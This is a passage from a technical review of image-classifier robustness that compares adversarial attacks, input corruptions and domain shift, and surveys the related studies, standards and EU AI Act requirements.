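For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the images confidently assigned to a class had an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class. The network therefore assigns high confidence to an enormous range of images that look like noise to people. The result was similar for CLIP, whose full-size images have 150,528 colour values. The effective dimension was over 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and just as high for a meaningless string of letters.

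Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy rose as the effective dimension fell, but even the most robust networks had an effective dimension of about 250, some 25 times the figure for photographs. ImageNet networks showed a similar trend. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, a few classes had much lower effective dimensions, such as 80 for deer and 133 for dogs, and samples from these classes looked recognisable.

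Salvatore and colleagues propose that the high dimension causes the vulnerability, because a region that extends in almost every direction passes close to every image. They support this with a model in which the region is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a $D$-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}$$

plus a term that is zero if the ellipsoid is wide enough. For $D=3{,}072$, this part of the distance is 2 when $d$ is 3,060, but 470 when $d$ is 250 and 510 when $d$ is 10.

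The model predicts the direction of the trend correctly but not its size. An attack that changes each colour value by up to 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3. If the distance were 470 at 250 dimensions, no such attack could succeed, yet these attacks fool the best CIFAR-10 network in the study on about 20 of every 100 images. The model also assumes that the dimension is the cause. For real networks, the evidence is only a correlation, because none of the 18 had been trained specifically to lower the dimension.

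The correlation could have other causes. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so samples that stay close to their starting points have a high participation ratio whatever the shape of the region. A very small change is enough to make an ordinary network confidently classify noise as "cat". Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive, so the change must be larger, and less of the original noise remains in the sample. Lower sensitivity could therefore produce both the robustness and the lower dimension. The threshold of 0.9 may also contribute, because robust networks typically give a correctly classified test image a probability of only 60 to 70%, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. The same threshold therefore selects much more extreme inputs for robust networks.

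The comparison with people is also uneven. People would still recognise a cat in a photograph after a faint change in any of the 3,072 directions, so the set of images they confidently call cats is larger than the set of natural cat photographs. The noise images show that networks accept far more images than people do, but the ratio of 3,060 to 10 doesn't measure how many more.

Despite these problems, the finding fits well with the off-manifold account. If a network's region for "cat" extends in nearly all directions and photographs vary in only a few, most short routes from a photograph of a dog into that region will leave the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues draw the same conclusion, but allow that adversarial examples can also lie on the manifold. To show that the dimension itself matters, researchers would have to lower it without adversarial training and test whether the network became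 harder to attack.

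## Cases that fit more than one kind

A change can fall into one category by its cause and another by its direction relative to the data manifold. To separate the possibilities, we can ask whether someone chose the change to make a particular model fail, how large it is, whether it affects one input or the whole distribution, and whether it leaves the manifold, defined here by the training images. The table gives the answers for five hard cases.

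| Case | Aimed at the model? | Size in pixel values | What changes | Off the manifold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog on a road camera | no | large | one image, or the distribution if fog is common | only if the training images lack fog |
| The worst rotation for each image | yes | large | one image | not if the training images vary in angle |
| A printed sticker on a road sign | yes | large, within a small area | every photograph of that sign | depends on the pattern |
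| Photographs selected because a network fails on them | only through the selection | none | the distribution | probably not |
| A degraded scan from a new hospital | no | no clean original to compare with | both | partly |

### Fog and other rare conditions

The same foggy photograph can be an example of input corruption or of domain shift, depending on where it was taken. Fog is an input corruption in a city where it is rare. In a city that is foggy most mornings, fog is a normal feature of the images there, and moving a network to that city is a domain shift.

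Suppose a sign classifier is right on 95% of clear photographs and 60% of foggy ones. Its overall accuracy is 94.3% when 2% of photographs are foggy and 74% when 60% are. A corruption test that adds fog to every photograph gives 60%. The network handles fog equally well in all three cases, and the figures differ only because the share of foggy photographs differs.

Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, use this difference to define the two threats. They model an image as the product of several stages: objects and their surroundings make up a scene, a sensor records it, and a rendering step such as compression produces the final image. Each stage has its own probabilities. A corrupted image is one in which the surroundings, sensor or rendering took an improbable value, while the probabilities themselves stayed the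 same. For a weather condition $e$, this means

$$p(E=e)<\delta,$$

where $E$ is the weather and $\delta$ is a small threshold. In a distribution shift, the probabilities change. Snow in Egypt or Florida is therefore a corruption, but collecting images of road signs in another country is a shift, because the signs, languages and landscape all differ.

Applying this definition requires choosing a threshold and a starting distribution. Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge that if the assumed process never produces corrupted images, a test set of altered images is a distribution shift. Their categories also differ from common usage. They list line drawings and cartoons as rendering corruptions, alongside JPEG compression, whereas researchers who use PACS treat the change from photographs to sketches as domain shift.

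They proposed the model because they found that hardly any of 53 studies of non-adversarial robustness, published between 2013 and 2021, defined robustness mathematically. Researchers in 18 of the studies trained networks on corrupted images, and in 10 of those the training corruptions appeared to match the test ones. Such a test gives little evidence of how a network would perform in rare conditions that nobody anticipated.

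### Rotations and blurs chosen by an attacker

A tilted photograph may come from a loose camera mount, or from an attacker who tried many angles and kept one that caused an error. If the attacker picks the worst member of a set of changes $C$ for each image, the accuracy that remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{c\in C}\mathbf 1\{f(c(x))=y\}\Big],$$

where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

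A network might classify 100 photographs correctly, but fail on 10 of them when they are slightly rotated and on a different 10 when they are slightly blurred. Its average accuracy over the two corruptions and its accuracy under the worse one are both 90%. An attacker who can choose between the corruptions for each photograph reduces accuracy to 80%. With the 75 versions of each photograph in ImageNet-C, the gap could be much wider. The attacker can easily try all 75, so needs no gradients.

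The usual limits on perturbation size, such as 8/255 per colour value, are of little use for rotation and blur. Even a small rotation moves the edge of a dark sign across a bright sky, so some colour values change by almost their full range. Drenkow and colleagues make the same point about salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. A sensible threat model would limit the angle of rotation or the strength of the blur.

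The worst rotation can also stay on the manifold. In the FONTS dataset of Stutz and colleagues, rotation is one of the manifold's six dimensions, so an attacker who only rotates letters within the range used to generate the data stays on it. The change resembles domain shift in its direction, but it is an attack because an adversary chose it. The worst blur probably leaves the manifold if the network was trained on sharp photographs, but not if it was trained on web images.

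### Stickers on road signs

In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and co-workers put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A network then read it as a speed limit sign in most frames of a video taken from a moving car. An attacker of this kind controls neither the camera nor the weather, so one printed pattern has to work from many distances and angles. If any wrong answer will do, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim V}\big[L\big(f(v(p)),\,y\big)\big],$$

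where $p$ is the pattern and $v$ is a set of viewing conditions that turns the scene containing it into a photograph. The maximum over patterns makes this an attack, and the average over viewing conditions is like that in a corruption benchmark. In Drenkow and colleagues' model, the attacker intervenes on the surroundings instead of on the finished image, so sensor noise and compression come after the attack.

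The sticker doesn't need to be faint, because a person who notices it still sees a stop sign. The main limit is its area. On a 32-by-32-pixel image, a sticker of 5 by 5 pixels covers 75 of the 3,072 colour values. Changing each by 0.5 gives an $L_2$ length of 4.3, more than eight times the usual limit. By Fawzi and colleagues' formula, an attacker confined to 75 random dimensions needs a change about 6.4 times as long as the smallest unrestricted one, or 1.6 if the smallest is 0.25. This is only a rough guide, because a sticker's pixels are not a random subspace, but it suggests that a small sticker allows more than enough change to fool the network.

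It is hard to say in general whether putting an adversarial sticker on a sign moves the image off the data manifold. Ordinary street photographs include signs with stickers and graffiti, so an image of a sign with a sticker might be closer to the training data than one with a faint digital perturbation.

### Photographs selected because a network fails

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. Dan Hendrycks and co-workers released it in 2019, keeping only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. They called these natural adversarial examples, although they had not perturbed the images. The photographs are real, so they presumably lie on or near the manifold of natural photographs. Because there is no perturbation, there is no direction to measure or size limit to describe the test.

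The selection is a covariate shift because it changes how often different images occur without changing the labelling rule. It is unusual because it results from the network's own errors. The photographs are aimed at that ResNet-50 and only indirectly at other networks.

A network can do badly on photographs selected because a different network misclassified them. Suppose networks A and B each misclassify 2,000 of 10,000 candidate photographs, and 1,200 of these errors are shared. B is right on 80% of all the candidates, but on only 40% of those that A got wrong. B's score on the selected photographs therefore depends on both its accuracy and how much its errors overlap with A's. ImageNet-A was selected in this way, so a low score on it doesn't estimate accuracy on photographs from any natural source.

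### A degraded scan from a new hospital

A noisy scan from a new hospital combines domain shift with input corruption. A defender of the geometric classification could argue that the three categories are directions of change that can be added together, so one input can fit more than one category.

In the flat model, anyone who knows the subspace can split a change into the part along the manifold and the part off it, without choosing a single label for a scan. Suppose the new hospital's images are displaced by 5 units along the subspace, and its scanner adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The displacement contributes 25 to the squared length of the total change, and the noise contributes about 30.7, nearly all of it off the manifold. About 55% of the squared length is therefore off the manifold.

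This is the best way to read the geometric classification, and it handles mixtures well, but it doesn't capture whether a change is aimed at the model. If the network's weights are mostly off-manifold, sensor noise and an attack both move the input mostly off the manifold, although only the attack is directed towards the decision boundary. Capturing this difference would require a third quantity, the distance moved towards the boundary, which depends on the network as well as the data. Even that wouldn't help with ImageNet-A, because there is no change to split up.

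Separating the two causes takes four test sets: clean and degraded scans from the original hospitals, and clean and degraded scans from the new one. In an invented example, accuracy is 95% on clean scans from the original hospitals, 88% on those scans with added noise, 85% on clean scans from the new hospital and 62% on noisy scans from the new hospital. The combined loss is 33 points, 16 more than the sum of the separate losses (7 and 10 points), and testing each change alone would miss those extra 16 points.

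### Safe and unsafe changes

Changes to an input can also be classified by their effect on the correct label rather than by their source. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, call a change safe if the label stays correct and unsafe if it doesn't. Norms can't be used to distinguish the two. In one of their examples, heavy noise, motion blur and raised saturation are each applied to a photograph of rose hips. Each change has an $L_\infty$ size of 240/255, which is the largest change to any colour value, and the photograph still shows rose hips. Another change of the same $L_\infty$ size turns it into a picture of something else.

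Their alternative measure, *projected displacement*, compares a change $\delta$ to an image $x$ with the directions from $x$ to training images $\tilde x$ of other classes:

$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde x}\ \frac{\max\big(\delta\cdot(\tilde x-x),\,0\big)}{\beta\,\|\tilde x-x\|^2},\qquad \beta=\tfrac12.$$

For ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues use 50 representative images from each class. Moving halfway to one of these images gives a value of at least 1 on their measure. The measure is *anisotropic*, meaning it depends on a change's direction as well as its length, and *local*, meaning the same change can get different values on different images.

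For example, two unrelated images with 3,072 colour values each, the same mean colour value and a standard deviation of 0.25 are about 19.6 units apart. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves an image 5.5 units, but in a direction nearly perpendicular to the line between the two images, so its value for that line is typically 0.01. Halving the contrast moves the image 6.9 units and gives a value of about 0.5, because removing an image's own content brings it closer to every other image.

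Muthukumar and colleagues tested the measure on 150 combinations of corruption type and severity, each applied to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Their unsafe changes were the differences between pairs of photographs from different classes. A limit of 1 admitted most of the corruptions and excluded the unsafe changes, which no $L_\infty$ limit could do. DreamSim, a network tuned to human judgements of similarity, also separated the two groups. Severe weather and digital corruptions often exceeded the limit, as expected from the contrast calculation. But the unsafe changes were easy to exclude because each replaced a whole photograph with another. A small edit that turns a 3 into an 8 would be a harder test.

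Muthukumar and colleagues also attacked six adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with $L_\infty$ changes of up to 16/255, then limited projected displacement to 16/255 as well. With the added limit, the most robust network's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%. The accuracy of XCiT-L12, a transformer, rose from 4% to 17%, and it overtook another network. The researchers take the higher accuracies as a sign that the new limit excludes unsafe changes.

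This conclusion is doubtful. An extra restriction can only shrink the set of allowed changes, so accuracy under the best possible attack can't fall. The new limit, about 0.06, is also far below the value of 1 that separated safe from unsafe changes in the other experiment. Muthukumar and colleagues computed the attacks for the $L_\infty$ limit and only afterwards adjusted them to meet the new one, though they note that attacks designed for a particular threat model often give lower accuracies.

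Projected displacement is more useful for deciding which changes any robustness test should include than for distinguishing the three threats. Light fog, sensor noise and an imperceptible adversarial perturbation are all safe, because none of them changes the correct label.

### Definitions in technical standards

The German standards institute DIN (2020), in its specification DIN SPEC 92001-2, divides robustness into two categories based only on whether someone aimed the change at the model. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), adversarial robustness in the specification concerns deliberately harmful inputs, while corruption robustness concerns differences between development and deployment data, including dataset shift and geometric changes such as rotation. "Corruption" in this specification is therefore close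 to what machine learning researchers call distribution shift.

DIN's scheme removes the need to decide whether fog is a corruption or a new domain, or which part of a hospital's bad scan comes from noise. Worst-case rotation is still hard to classify. Rotation belongs under corruption robustness, but an attacker who searches for the worst angle is optimising, and OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes DIN's adversarial category as covering attacks with mathematically optimised perturbations.

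According to Wang, Ai and colleagues, the 2022 draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines a domain as the set of possible inputs to a network, characterised by attributes of the environment. Unlike a domain in Ben-David and colleagues' theory, this set has no probabilities attached. If a developer declares a domain that includes fog with visibility down to 50 metres, moving the camera to a foggier city doesn't change the domain unless visibility there drops below 50 metres. The developer has to state such limits before anyone can test whether the network works within them. The final version of the standard (ISO, 2023) also has a clause on the notion of domain, and a draft of the next part, ISO/IEC 24029-3, lists in-domain robustness and adversarial robustness under separate headings.

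### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law also distinguishes these threats by intent. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those in medical devices. Its paragraph on robustness requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's outputs and names adversarial examples.

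Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match the Act's robustness paragraph to noise and distribution shift, and its cybersecurity paragraph to adversarial robustness. They read the wording as slightly stricter for accidental causes, perhaps because a provider has more control over these than over attackers. They also find the division inconsistent, because a certificate under the older EU Cybersecurity Act can count as evidence for the cybersecurity requirements even though that law covers both accidental and deliberate threats.

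Article 15 does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which cover areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Article 15 gives no test or minimum score, and Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that providers have little concrete guidance on how to show compliance.

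The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, is responsible for meeting both paragraphs. For a system that reads medical scans, this means testing noise, blur and different scanners as well as deliberate attacks. The provider can use the same altered images for both kinds of test if it scores them differently. For scans rotated by accident, it would measure average accuracy over the angles that occur in practice, but if a fraudster could rotate them, it would measure accuracy at the worst angle for each scan. A fraudster might also submit an unaltered scan that the system is known to misread. Nobody designed that scan to cause a mistake, so it may not count as an adversarial example, but the broader wording about exploiting vulnerabilities probably covers it.

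The Act applies to whole systems, not just the networks inside them. Article 15 allows a provider to achieve robustness through backups, so a system that rejects a noisy scan and prompts the user for another might comply even if its network would have misread the first one.

Different tests also need different kinds of access. Anyone who can submit images and see the network's outputs can run a corruption test, but a white-box attack requires the network's parameters, so only the provider or an evaluator with the same access can run it. A test for domain shift needs labelled scans from the new hospital, which the provider may not have. Nolte and colleagues point out that organisations using a high-risk system must take technical and organisational measures to follow its instructions for use. It is unclear whether this obliges a hospital to measure accuracy on its own scans, although the hospital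 may be the only party able to do so.

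## Whether robustness to one kind of change protects against the others

Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, so a developer who uses it will want to know whether it also helps with sensor noise, fog or a new hospital's scanner. A single overall robustness score can't show this, because the usual scores for the three threats measure different things.

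### Why the three scores can't be averaged

Scores for the three kinds of robustness can all be percentages, but a one-point difference in one isn't equivalent to a one-point difference in another. A corruption score averages a network's performance over a fixed list of degradations. A domain shift score compares its accuracy on two sources of images. Robust accuracy estimates how often the network stays correct under the worst change within a chosen limit.

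Suppose network A is right on 80% of corrupted images, 75% of images from a new hospital and 40% of images under attacks of up to 8/255, and network B scores 75%, 70% and 55%. B has the higher average, 66.7% to A's 65%. If the evaluator allows attacks of only 4/255, the same networks' accuracy under attack might rise to 62% for A and 65% for B, which would give A the higher average, 72.3% to B's 70%.

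The scores also err in different ways. A stronger attack can only lower an estimate of robust accuracy, whereas adding a corruption to the list can raise or lower the mean score. Small details of a test can greatly change the result. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an ImageNet network trained on noisy images. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise themselves, but only 10% on ImageNet-C's published files, which are also lightly compressed. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that one model's lead over another may disappear when the same shift becomes slightly stronger.

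It is safer to train one architecture with and without a given method and look at the change in each score separately. That shows whether protection transfers, without having to convert one score into another.

### Noise injection under three tests

Levi and colleagues tested their training method, noise injection, against all three kinds of change. They give the network an extra input that carries only a random number, redrawn for each image in every pass through the training set. Trainable weights connect this input to the next layer. One version injects noise only at the input, and another also injects it into every hidden layer. After training, they set the noise to zero.

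Let $W$ be the weights on the noise, $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ its variance, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the signals that the noise disturbs. For weak noise that averages zero, injection adds roughly

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma_\epsilon^2\,W^{\top}HW$$

to the training loss. Training can reduce this penalty by shrinking $W$ or by lowering the curvature $H$. With lower curvature, random disturbances raise the loss less.

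Training directly on noisy images also lowers the curvature, but the network has no separate weights with which to turn the noise down, so it becomes less accurate on clean images. On Fashion-MNIST, a convolutional network scored 91.0% on clean images without any of these methods, 89.0% with strong noise injection at the input and 84.1% after training on noisy images, though the last figure varied widely between runs. "Strong" here means enough noise to make the loss rise sharply early in training before falling again. With still more noise, the network learns nothing.

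Strong injection at the input helped most against Gaussian noise, both in the convolutional network and in a fully connected one. This version of the method also most resembles the test. For the shift from MNIST to USPS digits, the ranking of the methods depended on the architecture. The table gives accuracy on USPS in per cent for strong injection in every layer and for dropout, a common method that switches off random neurons during training. The ranges are two standard deviations over ten runs.

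| Training method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 87.5 ± 1.2 | 83.8 ± 4.6 |
| Strong noise injection in every layer | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 89.7 ± 2.0 |

The ranges for the convolutional network overlap slightly, so dropout's lead in the fully connected network is the clearer result. Levi and colleagues don't expect noise injection to generally beat other methods on shifts much larger than this one.

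On Fashion-MNIST, dropout did best against FGSM, the single-step attack, but noise injection did best against PGD. Anyone choosing between the two methods from one test could therefore easily have picked the wrong one for another. The PGD result deserves more weight because PGD is usually the stronger attack. However, both attacks follow the gradient, so neither can rule out gradient masking, and Levi and colleagues call these results preliminary.

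### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The best theoretical reason to expect some transfer is that errors under random noise and errors under attack belong to the same region of input space. For a flat boundary, the certified radius of randomized smoothing is the exact distance to the boundary, and Ford and colleagues use the same formula to predict how far away the nearest error is. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ pushes a share $\mu$ of an image's copies across the boundary, its distance is

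$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image are about 5.5 away, more than 20 times as far.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues find it intriguing that networks seem robust to random noise but are so vulnerable to attack. Ford and colleagues argue that a network's error rate in noise largely explains this vulnerability. They tested this on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks by finding the noise level that produced a 1% error rate for each image, then using PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances to these errors were close to those predicted for a flat decision boundary. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network differed most from the prediction, and its errors were further away than predicted.

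For noisy images, a theorem limits how far away the nearest error can be, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. If a share $\mu$ of an image's noisy copies are errors, and $\mu$ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. For this median distance to be 0.5 at $\sigma=0.1$, the error rate in noise can be at most $\Phi(-5)$, or about 3 in 10 million. The theorem doesn't cover clean images, for which the evidence is the experiment with PGD.

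The link also provides an easy check on new defences. Real robustness to small changes usually brings some robustness to noise, so a defence that doesn't improve accuracy in noise is suspect. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had only masked the gradient, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise.

### What training on noise does to off-manifold weights

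Adversarial training and training on noise both tend to shrink the flat model's off-manifold weights. If the weight vector has length 10 and an image with the label $+1$ has a score of 3, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the average logistic loss on that image from 0.05 to about 0.075, and an attack of length 0.1 raises the loss to about 0.13. Both increases depend on the weight vector's length but not its direction, so the two kinds of training should have similar effects.

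Kindermans and Staats (*When adversarial examples are excusable*, 2022) found this pattern in a controlled visual task where the correct boundary between classes was known. Confining attacks to the data manifold reduced adversarial errors by 90%. Training on Gaussian noise, which they describe as inflating the manifold, had a similar effect on attacks that could leave it. In both cases, the remaining errors tended to lie near the correct boundary, where the images were hard for people too.

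By the same reasoning, robustness should transfer much less to other changes. In the flat model, dimming an image or moving to a new domain changes the score only through the on-manifold weights, so shrinking the off-manifold ones makes no difference. If real networks behave like the flat model, those that are robust to attacks should also be robust to noise, but not necessarily to contrast loss or domain shift.

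### Adversarial training and common corruptions

Whether adversarial training helps against corruptions in general depends on the size of the training attacks. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $L_\infty$ attacks of different sizes and tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruption types to CIFAR-10's test images. Accuracy on the corrupted images was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with attacks of up to 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. Large attacks lower accuracy on clean images so much that accuracy on corrupted images falls too. The network with the highest accuracy under adversarial attack is therefore not the best choice against corruption.

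The next table gives their results, as accuracies in per cent, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They searched for the best attack size or noise level for each method.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, $L_\infty$ | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
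| Adversarial, $L_2$ | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 9 points on CIFAR-10 but by less than 1 point on ImageNet-100. Adding noise to half of the training images worked better on both datasets and didn't require generating adversarial examples, although it reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 by nearly 3 points. Part of its advantage is unsurprising because the test corruptions include Gaussian noise. The search for the best settings also makes these methods look slightly better than they would in practice if developers don't know which corruptions to tune for.

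Adding noise to every image did worse because the network adapted to one particular noise level. Noise at a fixed level almost always has nearly the same length, so the noisy copies of each image lie on a thin shell around it. Training on the shell doesn't guarantee a low loss inside it. In Kireev and colleagues' test, the loss of a network trained this way was lowest when the test noise was almost as strong as the training noise, and it rose as the noise got weaker. Adversarial training did not have this problem, and it protected against corruptions much larger than the $L_2$ attacks used in training, which had a length of 0.1, about a tenth of the corruptions' typical length.

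### Why two studies found no benefit

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They wanted a list of common changes that was complete, included only changes that harm a network, and counted no weakness twice. Training on any one of three noise types protected against the other two, so they kept only Gaussian noise. They kept one of four blurs for the same reason. The final list has ten changes, including rotation, translation and upside-down images.

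They trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into five broad classes, such as birds and dogs. They measured robustness by dividing a network's accuracy on changed images by its accuracy on unchanged images. The table compares ordinary training with adversarial training using PGD.

| Change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Periodic artefacts | 0.81 | 0.88 |
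| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Contrast loss | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Partial covering | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The mean is the same, but "independent" describes these results poorly, because adversarial training helped a lot against noise and blur and did real harm under contrast loss and translation. The gains and losses cancel out for this list of corruptions. If the noise score is counted three times and the blur score four times, to match the mix of corruptions in ImageNet-C, the mean is 0.83 with ordinary training and 0.88 with adversarial training. Whether adversarial training "helps against corruption" therefore depends partly on which corruptions are included and how they are weighted.

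Laugros and colleagues have a stronger case in the other direction. They trained a network on all ten changes, which raised its mean score from 0.85 to 0.97. Under white-box PGD, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network and 0.42 for the one trained on PGD. The training changes included Gaussian noise, which Ford and colleagues found moderately helpful against attacks. Both findings can be true because, when an attack fools a network on nearly every image, a modest increase in the distance to the decision boundary hardly affects the score.

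Adversarial training did even worse on *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019), a test set of handwritten digits with 15 corruptions, including fog, rotation, zigzag lines and a stripe of inverted colours. A plain convolutional network correctly classified 99.22% of clean digits and 91.21% of corrupted ones. All four adversarial defences that Mu and Gilmer tested did worse than the plain network on the corrupted digits, and adversarially trained networks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors.

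The likely cause is that almost every pixel in an MNIST digit is close to 0 (black) or 1 (white), so an adversarially trained network can learn to round each pixel to 0 or 1, with a threshold of about 0.5. An attack that changes pixels by at most 0.3 then has almost no effect, but fog that raises a black background to 0.6 makes the whole background white after rounding. Ford and colleagues had already found that such a network gained robustness to small attacks but not to noise, because its decision boundary is far from flat. Photographs contain many intermediate colour values, so rounding would destroy much more information, and the MNIST result is weak evidence about networks trained on photographs.

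### High and low frequencies

Across these studies, adversarial training tends to make networks for photographs more robust to noise and blur but less robust to fog and contrast loss. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains much of this pattern by frequency. An image is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies forming broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies forming edges and fine texture. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so relative to the image's own content, it is strongest at high frequencies. Blur removes high frequencies, while fog and contrast loss mainly alter low ones.

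Yin and colleagues measured a network's sensitivity to different frequencies by adding one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an $L_2$ norm of 4, and recording the error rate. An ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained on noise or on attacks were far more robust at high frequencies but somewhat less robust at the lowest. Under stronger noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two.

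The table shows how this affected percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The last column is for a network trained with AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of image transformations. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test includes them. The bottom row gives the mean corruption error, measured here relative to the ordinary network, so lower is better.

| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
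|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast loss | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 96.4 |
| Mean accuracy, 15 types | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |
| Mean corruption error | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

Adversarial training raised mean accuracy by nearly 4 points but made the mean corruption error worse. Under changed brightness, the ordinary network's error rate was only 5%, so the rise to 13% multiplies the corruption error by about 2.6. Under shot noise, the error rate fell from 32% to 17%, which roughly halves the corruption error. The 8-point rise therefore outweighs the 15-point fall when the mean corruption error is calculated. A paper could reach opposite conclusions about the same network depending on which of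 the two measures it reported.

Adversarial training raised mean accuracy in Ford and colleagues' earlier experiments, but Kireev and colleagues found that it lowered mean accuracy slightly at the usual attack size of 8/255. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to a different architecture and training settings.

The frequency explanation fits the geometric account fairly well. Natural images vary most at low frequencies, so high-frequency directions are roughly the low-variance ones in which decision boundaries tend to tilt. Training on noise or attacks makes the network less sensitive to high frequencies. The network then has to rely more on low frequencies, which would explain why fog and contrast loss do more damage after such training.

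The account has limits, though. Yin and colleagues trained a network with random noise that had the same frequency content as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but worse in fog, where its accuracy at the highest severity fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies much more easily than low ones, which contain most of the picture. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes robustness to fog, haze and contrast as harder to obtain than robustness to noise. Frequency also doesn't obviously explain the loss under translation that Laugros and colleagues found, since moving a picture sideways barely changes the strength of each wave in it.

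Attacks can exploit low frequencies as well as high ones. PGD perturbations for the ordinary network contained more high frequencies than natural images do, but those for the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency. Removing high frequencies from the input, as JPEG compression does, therefore probably won't stop an attacker, who can look for perturbations that cause errors at the remaining frequencies.

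The trade-off between noise and fog came from training on only one kind of change. It is not inevitable, since AutoAugment improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruption types. But the network that Laugros and colleagues trained on ten different changes was still defenceless against white-box attacks, so varied augmentation should not be relied on as an adversarial defence.

### Transfer to domain shift

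There is less evidence on domain shift, and it is more mixed. Kireev and colleagues cite Taori and colleagues' finding that gains on synthetic corruptions don't necessarily carry over to real shifts. They also cite one counterexample, in which training for synthetic blur helped with naturally blurred photographs. Because both training and testing involved blur, the counterexample shows transfer from artificial to real blur more than transfer from corruption to a new domain.

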